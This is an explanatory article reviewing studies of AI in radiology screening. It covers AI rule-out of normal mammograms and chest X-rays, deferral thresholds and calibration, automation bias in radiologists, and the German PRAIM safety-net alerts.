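In AITIC, standard double reading also covered the low-scoring scans, so the researchers could see immediately which cancers the AI strategy would have missed. Europa Press' *La IA incrementa en un 15% la tasa de detección de cáncer* gives the number of cancers that each strategy alone found.

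| | Standard reading found the cancer | Standard reading missed it |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy found the cancer | 174 | 54 |
| AI strategy missed it | 24 | Unknown |

ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026), a post by the company that makes Transpara, reports only 11 cancers missed with AI. Most likely, 11 of the 24 cancers were in scans that nobody would have read and the other 13 were in scans that radiologists read with AI support and did not recall, though neither account confirms this.

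If it is right, the trial separates two effects that MASAI combines. Rule-out lost 11 cancers, while AI-supported reading of the other scans gained 54 and lost 13, for a net gain of 41. The overall gain of 30 cancers therefore came from AI-supported reading, and leaving scans unread reduced it. Double reading every scan with AI support might have found more, although the shorter list and the prevalence effect may have helped the radiologists.

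According to ScreenPoint Medical, 10 of those 11 cancers (91%) had been noticed by only one of the two standard readers, which the company takes as a sign that they were subtle. Based on that figure, one radiologist reading all the low-scoring scans would have found about 6 of the 11 in 19,917 reads, or some 3,300 reads per cancer. The choice between routing these scans to one reader and ruling them out with none depends on whether finding those cancers is a good use of the radiologist's time, given what else she would be doing.

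The bottom right cell of the table is still unknown, because some women will have had cancers that both strategies missed. The researchers will need to follow the women for interval cancers and check the AI score of each earlier mammogram. If many of those mammograms scored below 8, the low-risk group is less safe than it now looks.

Longer follow-up of these women cannot show what would have happened if a programme had sent home those whose cancer only one strategy found, because they have already been diagnosed. To compare the harm from delayed diagnosis, researchers would have to randomise women and actually leave some scans unread. ScreenPoint Medical states that neither Transpara's FDA clearance nor its European certificate covers this use, and the AITIC researchers call for more work on the practice's safety, legal position and ethics.

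### How many scans can go unread?

As a programme raises the cut-off, the number of missed cancers grows slowly at first, then quickly. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated different cut-offs on 122,969 Norwegian exams, with double reading for every exam above the cut-off. The table gives the results per 10,000 women.

| Scans that nobody reads | Cancers found | Women recalled |
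|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 320 |
| Scores 1 to 5 | 60 | 260 |
| Scores 1 to 9 | 53 | 120 |

Leaving scans with AI scores of 1 to 5 unread halves the reading workload and misses about one cancer per 10,000 women, while 60 fewer women are recalled. The more aggressive version misses eight cancers instead of one.

Several datasets give an estimate of the share of cancers missed when roughly two-thirds of scans go unread, close to AITIC's cut-off. An early study described in AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* estimated that leaving 70% of scans unread would miss 0.3% of the cancers that screening had found, and leaving 80% unread would miss 2.6%. In the Norwegian sample of 949 cancers, 26 (2.7%) scored 1 to 7. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, describe a Norwegian tomosynthesis study by Moshina and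 colleagues that also found 2.7%, for a 70% cut in reading. For AITIC, the figure would be 5.6% (11 of 198).

The only prospective study of the four has the highest loss. With 11 cancers, chance could explain much of the gap, but it would be optimistic to plan a programme around the lowest of these figures.

### Chest X-rays that nobody reads

Ruling out disease is harder on a chest X-ray than on a mammogram, because a normal chest X-ray has to be free of dozens of conditions. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of software that picks out normal X-rays without a radiologist. The review calculated a sensitivity of 97.8% and concluded that such systems are ready for clinical practice, although only two of the studies were prospective.

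The counts behind that figure are more mixed. This table is based on the review's data for five of the studies.

| Study | X-rays left unread | Abnormal among the unread | Share of all abnormal X-rays missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner, Danish hospitals | 8.5% | 10 of 130 | 0.9% |
| Schalekamp, Dutch hospitals | 53.0% | 18 of 885 | 8.0% |
| Yoo, Korean health checks | 42.9% | 18 of 2,526 | 2.8% |
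| AlJasmi, visa checks in the United Arab Emirates | 71.5% | 749 of 936,252 | 3.8% |
| Subramanian, India | 99.8% | 1,011 of 1,010,825 | 33.3% |

A department that looked at only one of the last two columns could badly misjudge the software. In the Indian data, the software missed a third of abnormal X-rays, yet only one unread X-ray in 1,000 was abnormal, because abnormal X-rays were so rare there. The Danish software missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, but one in 13 of the X-rays it would have left unread was abnormal, because 72% of all X-rays in the sample were.

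The Danish study also shows that a cautious threshold may save little work in a hospital. By the review's counts, 130 of the study's 1,529 X-rays (8.5%) were sorted without a radiologist. The review lists this share as 28%, but that is the share of normal X-rays that the software recognised as normal.

The most impressive result in the review comes from a Russian study of 575,549 X-rays, apparently by Vasilev's group. It reports 290 misses and no false alarms. By its counts, 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, although Vasilev and colleagues say the usual figure is between 1% and 20%. The researchers may have classed as abnormal every X-ray that the software passed to a radiologist, which would make false alarms impossible. The more useful result is that 290 of the 315,491 X-rays the software called normal were abnormal, or about one in 1,100.

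None of these counts distinguishes a missed cancer from a missed old scar. A department would need to know which abnormalities its software overlooks and how often its radiologists overlook the same ones.

It would also need to know what counts as "normal". *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, the Dutch study in the table, used a product designed to find abnormalities. It scores each of ten findings from 0 to 100, so the researchers defined normality as 100 minus the highest score. If the highest score is 12, for a possible nodule, the X-ray has a normality of 88. A broken rib is not one of the ten findings, so an X-ray showing only that could count as almost perfectly normal.

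### Setting the confidence band

Deferral is meant to limit such errors by leaving doubtful scans to people. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version, called decision referral. The research team included staff of Vara, a Berlin company that develops mammography AI and funded the work.

The researchers chose the lower and upper thresholds using scans with known outcomes that they had not used for training. For each pair of thresholds they tried, they combined the AI's confident decisions with the radiologists' original decisions on the other scans and calculated the overall sensitivity and specificity. They chose the pair that gave the highest sensitivity without lowering specificity, then tested it on new scans.

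In the main example, 97% of cancers scored above the lower threshold, and 98% of healthy women scored below the upper one. In a programme that screens 10,000 women and would normally find 60 cancers, the software would class about 2 of those cancers as confidently normal and about 200 healthy women as suspicious.

The table shows how this worked on 82,851 exams from two German screening sites that had contributed nothing to the software's development.

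| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.8% | 94.4% |

The AI was less accurate than the average radiologist overall, but the two together did better than either alone because the AI decided only the scans it scored highest or lowest, where it was more accurate. Its AUC was 0.982 on those scans and 0.951 on all scans. It correctly classed 63% of exams as normal.

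Leibig and colleagues ran a simulation, unlike the later German PRAIM study described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. In practice, a score above the upper threshold would warn the radiologist, and Leibig and colleagues assumed that she would accept every warning. The data also included no interval cancers, so a cancer that both the original radiologists and the AI missed could not count against the AI.

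CoDoC, a system that Google researchers published in 2023, set its band by comparing the AI's scores and clinicians' decisions with the true diagnoses in past cases. In each range of scores, it left the decision to whichever had been right more often, the AI or the clinicians. Suppose that among scans with scores near 0.1, the AI was right 99.8% of the time and radiologists 99.5%, while near 0.5 the figures were 70% and 85%. CoDoC would let the AI decide the first group and leave the second to radiologists. The method does not need access to the AI's inner workings, but it depends on the clinicians whose past decisions it learned from, so a department with better or worse readers would need a different band.

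### Checking that confidence means something

A confidence rating is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. If a developer claims that 999 in 1,000 scans the software confidently dismisses are free of cancer, a programme can test the claim by following the women whose scans were dismissed and counting the cancers.

Cancer is rare in this group, so the test needs very many scans. A statistical rule of thumb is that if no cancers appear among n scans, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Finding no cancers in 3,000 dismissed scans is therefore compatible with a rate of one in 1,000. A programme would need 15,000 dismissed scans with no cancers to show that the rate is below one in 5,000.

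### The Dutch hybrid study

In 2025, Verboom and colleagues tested software that measured the uncertainty of its predictions and left uncertain exams to two radiologists. When a prediction was certain, according to Healthcare in Europe, the software cleared the woman if her probability of cancer was below a threshold and recalled her if it was above.

The study used 41,469 past exams from 15,522 women in the Dutch screening programme. According to Allegretto, in *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, the researchers split the women into two equal groups, chose the thresholds on the first and tested the strategy on the second. Radiologists read 61.9% of the exams. Recalls were 23.6 per 1,000 women, compared with 23.9 under double reading, and both strategies found 6.6 cancers per 1,000. (Allegretto prints these rates as percentages, but 6.6% would mean more than 2,700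 cancers in a dataset with 366.)

The certainty rating separated easier exams from harder ones. The AI's AUC was 0.96 on exams rated certain and 0.87 on those rated uncertain. Verboom told Allegretto that radiologists also made more mistakes on the uncertain exams. Deferral therefore sends radiologists the exams that they also find harder, and they may misread some of them.

Verboom's best measure was the entropy of the average probability of cancer in the most suspicious region. If that average is over repeated estimates, as in the invented example with five models, the measure cannot detect disagreement between them. It may still work well for choosing which scans to defer, as the AUC figures suggest, but it adds less to the risk score than the word "uncertainty" implies.

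The strategy would have missed one cancer that screening had found. The woman was 52 and had small calcifications in her right breast. The first radiologist read the breast as normal, the second found it suspicious, and arbitration led to a recall and a diagnosis of ductal carcinoma in situ. The AI gave her a low score with high certainty. One miss is a good result, but the test group had fewer than 200 screen-detected cancers, so the true miss rate could be as high as 3% or 4%.

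In an editorial on the study, the radiologist Pascal Baltzer wrote that about four in ten cases "did not require a second look", but no radiologist would have read those cases at all. Verboom is more cautious, telling RSNA that sending women home without a radiologist's reading is "not there yet". Her team also proposes a narrower version, quoted in AJMC, in which the AI decides alone only when the probability of cancer is low and its certainty is high. The AI could then still rule out cancer on its own, but it could not recall women without a radiologist.

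### Confident errors on unfamiliar scans

Calibration holds for the kind of scans the developer checked it on. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examined mammograms of women with past breast surgery or a biopsy clip, a small metal marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample. The table compares these mammograms with a reference group and counts only cancers that radiologists found.

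| | Reference group | Past surgery | Biopsy clip only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exams the AI rated as elevated risk | 3.1% | 6.2% | 6.5% |
| Cancers per 1,000 exams rated elevated | 136 | 49 | 49 |
| Cancers per 1,000 exams rated low | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The AI gave elevated ratings twice as often to women with surgery or a clip as to women in the reference group, and those ratings were only about a third as likely to mean cancer. An automatic recall threshold that worked in the reference group would therefore recall many of these women for scars and clips. Low ratings seem to have been about as reliable as in the reference group, which matters more for rule-out. But the confidence intervals for the two smaller groups run from 0.1 to more than 4 cancers per 1,000, so the cancer risk after a low rating could be several times higher than the table shows.

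An uncertainty measure meant to catch unfamiliar scans can miss them, because it comes from the same model that may be misreading them. A model can give an extreme score to an image unlike anything in its training data, and extreme scores are treated as confident. Testing at new sites, as Leibig and colleagues did, gives some reassurance, but their evaluation excluded mammography machines from smaller manufacturers, which had produced 12.3% of the images.

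A programme can reduce this risk by separately checking, before anyone uses the score, whether the software is designed to read that type of scan. It also needs to audit some of the scans that no human reads, because a high-confidence error in one of them would otherwise go unnoticed until the woman falls ill.

Scans that get no AI score also need a safe default. In GEMINI, an IT fault kept the exams of 4,992 women from the AI. De Vries and colleagues found that cancer was as common among these women as among the others, at about 10 per 1,000, and routine reading found it in roughly 51 of them. GEMINI's radiologists read every scan, and the fault harmed nobody, but a rule-out system that treated a missing score as a low one would have cleared the women with cancer without a radiologist reading their scans.

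## Should the radiologist see the AI's answer before or after reading?

Even in the Dutch hybrid study, radiologists had to read most exams, and with most AI tools they read every scan. A department therefore has to decide whether radiologists see the AI output from the start, as with a concurrent aid, or only after their own reading, as with a post-read check.

Suppose a mammogram shows a small cancer in the right breast, but the AI marks only a harmless calcification in the left. If the radiologist sees the mark first, it draws her attention to the left breast, and she may search the right one less thoroughly. Even if she notices a faint shadow in the right breast, she may judge it harmless because the AI left it unmarked. Psychologists call this second effect *anchoring*, the tendency to adjust too little from a starting point, which here is the AI's output.

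If the radiologist sees the AI's output only after her own read, it cannot affect her search. But when the AI is right and she is wrong, she has to reopen a case she has finished. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) cites psychological research on why people resist this. People favour evidence that supports a decision they have already made, and returning to a finished task takes effort. They also regret a reversed decision more, even when reversing it improves the outcome.

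### An experiment with X-rays of dogs

Fogliato and colleagues tested both arrangements on 19 veterinary radiologists who worked for Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each read the same 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings were present. The AI gave a confidence figure for every finding and marked those at 60% or above with a red flag. Eleven radiologists saw this output at the start, and the other eight saw it after giving provisional answers, which they could then change.

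| | AI shown at the start | AI shown after a provisional decision |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers that agreed with the AI | 91% | 89% |
| Flagged findings that readers called present | 71% | 65% |
| Unflagged findings that readers called present | 7% | 8% |
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right (clearest findings) | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong (clearest findings) | 62% | 66% |

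The "clearest findings" are those on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least. Showing the AI's answer early brought readers closer to it, whether or not it was correct. The difference in overall agreement is small but statistically significant (p = 0.04, one-sided). The differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

Findings close to the flag threshold give better evidence of anchoring. Confidence scores of 58% and 62% mean nearly the same thing, but only the second triggers a flag. Readers who saw the AI output first judged 20% of findings just below the threshold to be present and 48% of those just above it, a rise of 28 points. The other readers made nearly all their decisions before they saw any flags. Their figures were 25% and 40%, and this 15-point rise probably reflects real differences between the findings. The flags are the most likely reason for the additional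 13 points in the first group.

Seeing the AI's flags early made little difference for findings that need immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, early viewers called it present 67% of the time and late viewers 65%. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that readers may have worked harder on the critical findings and relied less on the flags, but they planned this comparison only after seeing the results.

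Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only 7% of the findings were present. A reader who called every finding absent would have scored 93%, better than either group. It is more useful to split the results by whether the AI was right. Early display raised accuracy by 2 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4 when the AI was wrong. With effects of that size, early display improves accuracy if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right far more often than that. However, this calculation treats a missed emergency and a trivial false alarm as equally bad, and 19 readers are too few to estimate either effect precisely.

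The eight readers who saw the AI's answers only after giving their own revised just 70 of 10,560 answers. The published percentages imply that they had initially rejected roughly 450 findings that the AI flagged, and they changed their minds about 47 of them, or about one in ten. Some of the findings they still rejected were false alarms, since only about half of all the AI's flags were correct. But if the radiologist in the invented department accepted correct alerts at the same rate, a post-read check would reduce her 15 misses only to about 14.

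Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, so the extra step added no measurable time. However, individual readers' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so the study could easily have missed a moderate delay. Late viewers still rated the AI's help with speed lower than early viewers did (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2) and found its output useful on fewer images (17%, compared with 36%). Radiologists who expect a check to be useless will probably skip through it.

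Early viewers sometimes disagreed with the AI. When they reported a finding it had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for late viewers. For critical findings, the figures were 22% and 9%. Disagreeing with the AI seems to have made early viewers doubt themselves, which is useful if the doubt is justified and a colleague is available.

The readers had one image per dog and no medical history, and no animal's treatment depended on their answers. Fogliato and colleagues report that earlier experiments on the same question, which used members of the public, had conflicting results. In one, people who had to decide before seeing the AI's advice followed wrong advice less often, while in another there was no difference.

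### When the AI misses the cancer

The veterinary study compared early and late display, but it had no readings without AI. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings with and without AI. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI while a camera tracked their eyes. At least six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with marks from Lunit's software on the screen. The AI had correctly marked 26 cancers, missed 14, and put false marks on the mammograms of 14 healthy women.

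For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% when reading alone to 39% with AI, or from about 10 cancers to five or six. The readers seem to have treated the absence of a mark as a sign that the breast was normal.

On those 14 mammograms, which the AI had wrongly marked, readers recalled fewer healthy women with AI than without it. Specificity rose from 21% to 39%, the opposite of what automation bias would produce. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram that six of the ten readers would have recalled without AI and two with it. The AI had marked three areas but gave them scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100, which may have reassured readers who were already worried about those areas.

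Readers recalled fewer women in the second round in both groups of mammograms. A general shift towards recalling less would lower sensitivity on the missed cancers and raise specificity on the false marks, even if no individual mark influenced a reader. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw the same combination in their Swedish study. The AI or practice may have caused the shift, and a control group that read twice without AI would help to separate the two effects.

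On the cancers the AI missed, eye tracking recorded 0.44 pauses per second when readers used AI and 0.47 when they didn't. This 6% reduction seems too small to explain why readers using AI found only about half as many of these cancers. They probably looked at some of them and judged them harmless, which would be anchoring and not a failure to search. The AuntMinnieEurope opinion piece *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* instead attributes the missed cancers to reduced search.

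Lowering the AI's threshold would leave fewer cancers unmarked, but the extra marks would take time to review. Median reading time was 25 seconds for mammograms with no marks and 34 seconds for those with four or more. The researchers, quoted in AuntMinnie, warned that changes to the software should not increase the number of marks.

The study included many AI errors by design, so it cannot show whether a concurrent aid does more harm than good. In the earlier example of 10,000 screened women, the AI missed 5 of 50 cancers. If a radiologist's sensitivity on those five fell from 71% to 39%, she would miss 1.6 more cancers. She would make up for this if the AI's marks raised her sensitivity on the other 45 by about 3.6 percentage points.

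*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) reports that radiologists with AI spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which is true as long as the cancer is in one of those areas. According to Hall (2025), 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and their AUC was 4% higher with AI, but sensitivity, specificity and reading time did not differ.

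AI marks can lead radiologists to search more of an image. In Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues' *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without boxes that simulated an AI with 80% sensitivity and specificity. When a box correctly marked a nodule or mass, they found it 1.3 seconds sooner but looked at more of the lungs and took 4.9 seconds longer to read the X-ray.

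One of the three radiologists agreed with 94.6% of the simulated AI's outputs. Without boxes, this radiologist found 8 of the 12 lesions on images where the simulated AI had marked nothing. With boxes, the radiologist found only 2. Yet the radiologist's overall sensitivity rose slightly, from 79.2% to 80.8%, and specificity rose from 63.3% to 81.7%. The radiologist had more or less reproduced the AI's performance, including its mistakes. The other two found slightly more of the 12 lesions with boxes than without, so a group average would have hidden the problem.

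### Does experience help?

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast findings. The researchers presented the software as an AI but had chosen its suggestions themselves. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the software, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

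| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did much worse when the suggestion was wrong, although the very experienced group did least badly. Inexperienced readers were the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. The table compares mammograms with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without AI, so part of each gap may be due to some mammograms being harder to rate. A wrong category also does not always change the woman's care.

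Experience seems to reduce automation bias without removing it, as Taib's readers also showed. In an editorial on Taib's study, which Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the radiologist Paola Clauser warns that experienced readers who have seen an AI perform well for years might also overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of its own cases.

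Dratsch suggested other safeguards in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), including showing the AI's confidence and making sure radiologists feel accountable for their decisions. Confidence scores could backfire, since a low score on a real cancer might reassure a reader, as low scores on false marks may have done in Taib's study.

Developers are trying to tell radiologists more about when the AI is reliable. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram Interpretation?* (Hall, 2026) describes one such system, with a sensitivity of 93% and a negative predictive value (the share of cleared exams that are free of cancer) of 94.6%. About one in 19 cleared exams would then contain cancer, far more than in ordinary screening, so the test set must have contained an unusual amount of cancer. Neither figure measures whether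 seeing the reliability information helps radiologists resist a wrong suggestion.

### Why radiologists also ignore good advice

*Automation neglect* means giving too little weight to an AI output that is right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied it in an experiment that varied whether professional radiologists saw AI predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI lacked. The contextual information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to radiologists giving the predictions too little weight and mistakenly treating the AI's evidence as independent of their own.

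A made-up case shows how these errors interact. From her own reading, a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI gives a high score, which is nine times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If this evidence is independent of hers, she should multiply the odds by nine:

1/9 × 9 = 9/9, or a probability of 50%.

If the radiologist treats the AI score as only three times as likely with disease as without it, her odds of disease become 3 to 9, a probability of 25%, which is too low.

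Now suppose the AI gave its high score because of a faint shadow that she had already taken into account. The score then adds little information, and the correct multiplier might be 2, for odds of 2 to 9, or 18%. If she again treats the AI as independent and multiplies by 3, she gets 25%, which is too high. The same habit leads her to give the score too little weight when it adds new information and too much when it reflects what she already knows.

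Radiologists and AI miss some of the same cancers. When both find nothing on a mammogram, the AI's agreement should therefore reassure the radiologist less than an independent colleague's would, though she may find it just as reassuring.

The experiments also test different things. Dratsch and Taib both included many wrong AI outputs, so readers had many chances to show automation bias. Agarwal and colleagues measured the average effect, which can be close to zero even if the AI helps on some scans and misleads on others. The effect may also depend on what readers must do to accept the AI's output. Accepting an unmarked scan requires no action, whereas accepting a mark means changing a decision or ordering more tests. The radiologists who used the embolism tool likewise rejected its positive flags far more often than its negative results.

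### When the AI reads first and a radiologist checks it

The AI can also complete a first read that a radiologist then checks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) compared this with checking a colleague's first read. They used mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had breast cancer. Either an AI or one of five radiologists read each case first, and four other radiologists served as second readers. The second readers saw the first reader's marks as identical boxes, could accept, dismiss or add to them, and made the final decision without arbitration.

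| | AI reads first | Radiologist reads first |
|---|---|---|
| First read: sensitivity | 83.6% | 84.3% |
| First read: specificity | 71.5% | 84.5% |
| Final decision: sensitivity | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| Final decision: specificity | 79.5% | 83.6% |
| Final decision: accuracy | 80.8% | 85.0% |

The AI-first arrangement was less accurate overall, although the second readers were better at correcting the AI's errors than their colleagues'. Adjusted for whether the first opinion was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when that opinion came from the AI. This was mostly because the second readers removed the AI's false alarms, but the AI had produced so many that plenty remained.

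Second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a colleague had marked. Each arrangement had roughly 184 cancer readings, so those dismissals lowered the AI-first arrangement's final sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. Without them, it would have been about 92%, slightly higher than when a radiologist read first.

False marks probably contributed to the dismissals, since 304 of the AI's 420 marks were false. In one of the study's two illustrated examples of dismissed cancers, the AI had also put a false mark on the other breast. Distrust of software cannot fully explain the dismissals, because in six of the 13 cases the second reader did not know whether the first reader was an AI.

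Second readers still anchored on the first read, keeping 201 of the 394 false alarms raised by first readers of both kinds. They removed the AI's false marks least often on benign masses (21%, compared with 63% on large benign calcifications). A radiologist checking an AI read therefore seems to catch the errors that are easiest to recognise and keep the more convincing ones.

The threshold may account for much of the result. The researchers set it to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, which left the AI with a much lower specificity. The readers also had no earlier mammograms. The researchers estimate that the AI-first arrangement would recall 20.8% of women at a normal cancer rate, compared with 4.8% for standard double reading in the Spanish AITIC trial. The comparison between the two arrangements is therefore more informative than the absolute figures. One of the researchers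 works for Hera-MI, which makes the software.

Checking an AI-drafted report is harder than checking a mark on one area of an image, because the draft also describes parts of the body where the AI found nothing. If the draft calls the lungs clear, a radiologist may search them less carefully, much as Taib's readers seem to have relied on the absence of a mark. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, warns in *Getting Along With AI* (Orenstein, 2025) that language models "have problems maintaining factual correctness".

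Drafting software shortened reporting times in the Singapore study, and one of the veterinary radiologists, who saw limited use for the current AI, thought an accurate draft to edit could increase productivity. But faster reporting does not show that radiologists caught the draft's mistakes. A good test would count false statements and omissions separately, because the mammography experiments suggest that omissions are harder to catch.

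### Should AI and radiologists do separate jobs?

Pranav Rajpurkar, a Harvard AI researcher and one of Agarwal's co-authors, and the physician-scientist Eric Topol argue that radiologists and AI should stop doing the same task side by side. Their editorial proposes three models for separating their roles, which RSNA summarises in *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*.

In the AI-first model, the AI does the initial work, such as gathering clinical context from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the scan, and the AI then writes the report and recommends follow-up. In case allocation, the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others, and the two work together on the rest.

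Rajpurkar argues that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves", so a clear division of labour would avoid both automation bias and automation neglect. He told Orenstein that case allocation is the most promising of the three. He cofounded a2z Radiology AI, which develops diagnostic software, so he has a commercial interest in how much work departments give to AI.

Agarwal's experiment gives the AI-first model some support if the AI only prepares the clinical context, because context improved radiologists' performance. This use would still need testing, since an AI summary that leaves out an earlier cancer could also mislead a radiologist. The support is weaker if the AI interprets the images first. In one of RSNA's examples, a trauma centre uses AI to review chest X-rays overnight. That is closer to the mammography study, in which radiologists removed many false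 alarms but also dismissed real cancers.

The doctor-first model keeps the AI from influencing the radiologist's interpretation. The veterinary experiment, in which readers ignored the AI's second opinion, is not evidence against it, because the AI does a different task in the doctor-first model. The model's drawback is that the AI never alerts the radiologist to disease she missed. That may be acceptable in teaching, where RSNA suggests the model for trainees, who need practice reading scans alone.

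Case allocation is the same approach as deferral, and simulations from Denmark, Australia and Germany support it. Agarwal and colleagues also support it, concluding that the best design assigns each case to a human or an AI, but rarely to a human with AI assistance. The AITIC trial instead favors AI assistance, because its gain probably came from AI-supported reading and not from the scans left unread.

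Allocation also removes the radiologist's chance to catch an AI error. On the cancers that the AI missed, Taib's readers still had a median sensitivity of 39%, despite their apparent automation bias. If nobody reads the scan, that figure is zero. Allocation therefore makes sense only where the AI misses very few cancers among the scans it clears. Both biases can still occur in the cases that an AI and a radiologist read together, presumably the unclear ones.

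Other specialists would rather improve the collaboration. Langlotz accepts that AI might work alone on some screening exams that are almost certainly normal, but he believes a human and an AI together are better than either alone, and that clinicians need training to use AI well. According to *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, the prevailing professional view is still that AI should assist radiologists. Even Rajpurkar acknowledges that the evidence on these biases comes from narrow tools, and that software that detects many conditions at once might change how well people work with AI.

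Much of the disagreement is about whether radiologists can learn when to trust AI. Agarwal and colleagues recommend separation only if the errors in how radiologists weigh AI predictions cannot be corrected. The double-reading study gives some reason to think these errors can be reduced. Second readers corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew whether an AI or a colleague had made the first read, and 13.6% when they did not. But knowing the source does not seem to have helped them recognise when the AI was right, since they dismissed seven of its correctly marked cancers when they knew and six when they did not.

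## What happens when AI checks a finished read or replaces the second reader?

If a radiologist has already formed an opinion, the AI's opinion matters only when it differs from hers, and a person then has to decide which is right. That person is often the radiologist who has just called the scan normal when the AI checks a finished read, or an arbitrator or panel when the AI is an independent second reader. The veterinary radiologists rarely changed their answers, and some of Sossavi's second readers dismissed cancers that the AI had correctly marked. Several large screening studies now show how often people accept the AI's correct warnings at a roughly normal workload.

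### The German safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports the results of PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women who attended German breast screening between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, they discuss it with a senior colleague in a consensus conference, Germany's form of arbitration.

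The software, made by Vara, tagged the least suspicious mammograms, about 57% of the total, as "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing until the radiologist had recorded her opinion. If she had called the mammogram normal, the software then showed an alert and marked the suspicious area, and she had to keep or change her opinion. The researchers call this feature the "safety net".

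The table follows the safety net through the AI group, the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used the software.

| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| AI score was high enough for an alert | 3,959 |
| Radiologist had called the mammogram normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
| Radiologist changed her opinion | 1,077 |
| Programme recalled the woman | 541 |
| Doctors diagnosed cancer | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the German alerts they saw. In the veterinary experiment, readers accepted only about one in ten of the flagged findings they had first rejected. The German alerts were rare and came only with the highest scores, which probably led radiologists to take them more seriously. Accepting an alert also committed the radiologist to little, because a consensus conference came next. Only half of the accepted alerts led to a recall.

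The safety net found one cancer for every 11 alerts, while GEMINI's post-read check found one for about every 120. This was mainly because GEMINI's software flagged far more mammograms (12.4%) and its alerts came only after two radiologists had agreed that the woman was healthy. De Vries and colleagues calculate that a higher threshold would have cut GEMINI's alerts from 1,345 to 896 and still found 10 of the 11 extra cancers.

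The PRAIM researchers write that the programme would have missed the 204 cancers without the safety net. That is certain only where both radiologists had called the mammogram normal. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the software, so the other could have found the same cancer without it.

Some of the 1,156 alerts that radiologists rejected were false alarms, but others may have been cancers. The researchers plan to find out from two to three years of follow-up. Until then, the study can show how many cancers the safety net found but not how many correct alerts radiologists rejected.

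### Cancers among mammograms tagged "normal"

The software scored every mammogram in the study, including those that both radiologists read in their ordinary viewer. This makes it possible to compare what radiologists found among the "normal" mammograms with and without the AI viewer.

| Mammograms the AI rated normal | Read with the AI viewer | Read without it |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
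| Women recalled anyway | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
| Cancers found | 20 (1 in 7,700) | 25 (1 in 4,300) |

Both cancer rates are very low, but radiologists found fewer cancers when they used the AI viewer. They found 20, and would have found about 36 at the rate in the right-hand column. The difference is of borderline statistical significance, and the two groups differed in other ways, but it is consistent with the tag making radiologists look less carefully. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged normal and 30 seconds on one with neither a tag nor an alert.

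The researchers suggest that the tag may usefully "exploit automation bias" by discouraging false recalls. These raw counts don't support that idea, because radiologists who used the AI viewer recalled slightly more of the women whose mammograms carried the tag.

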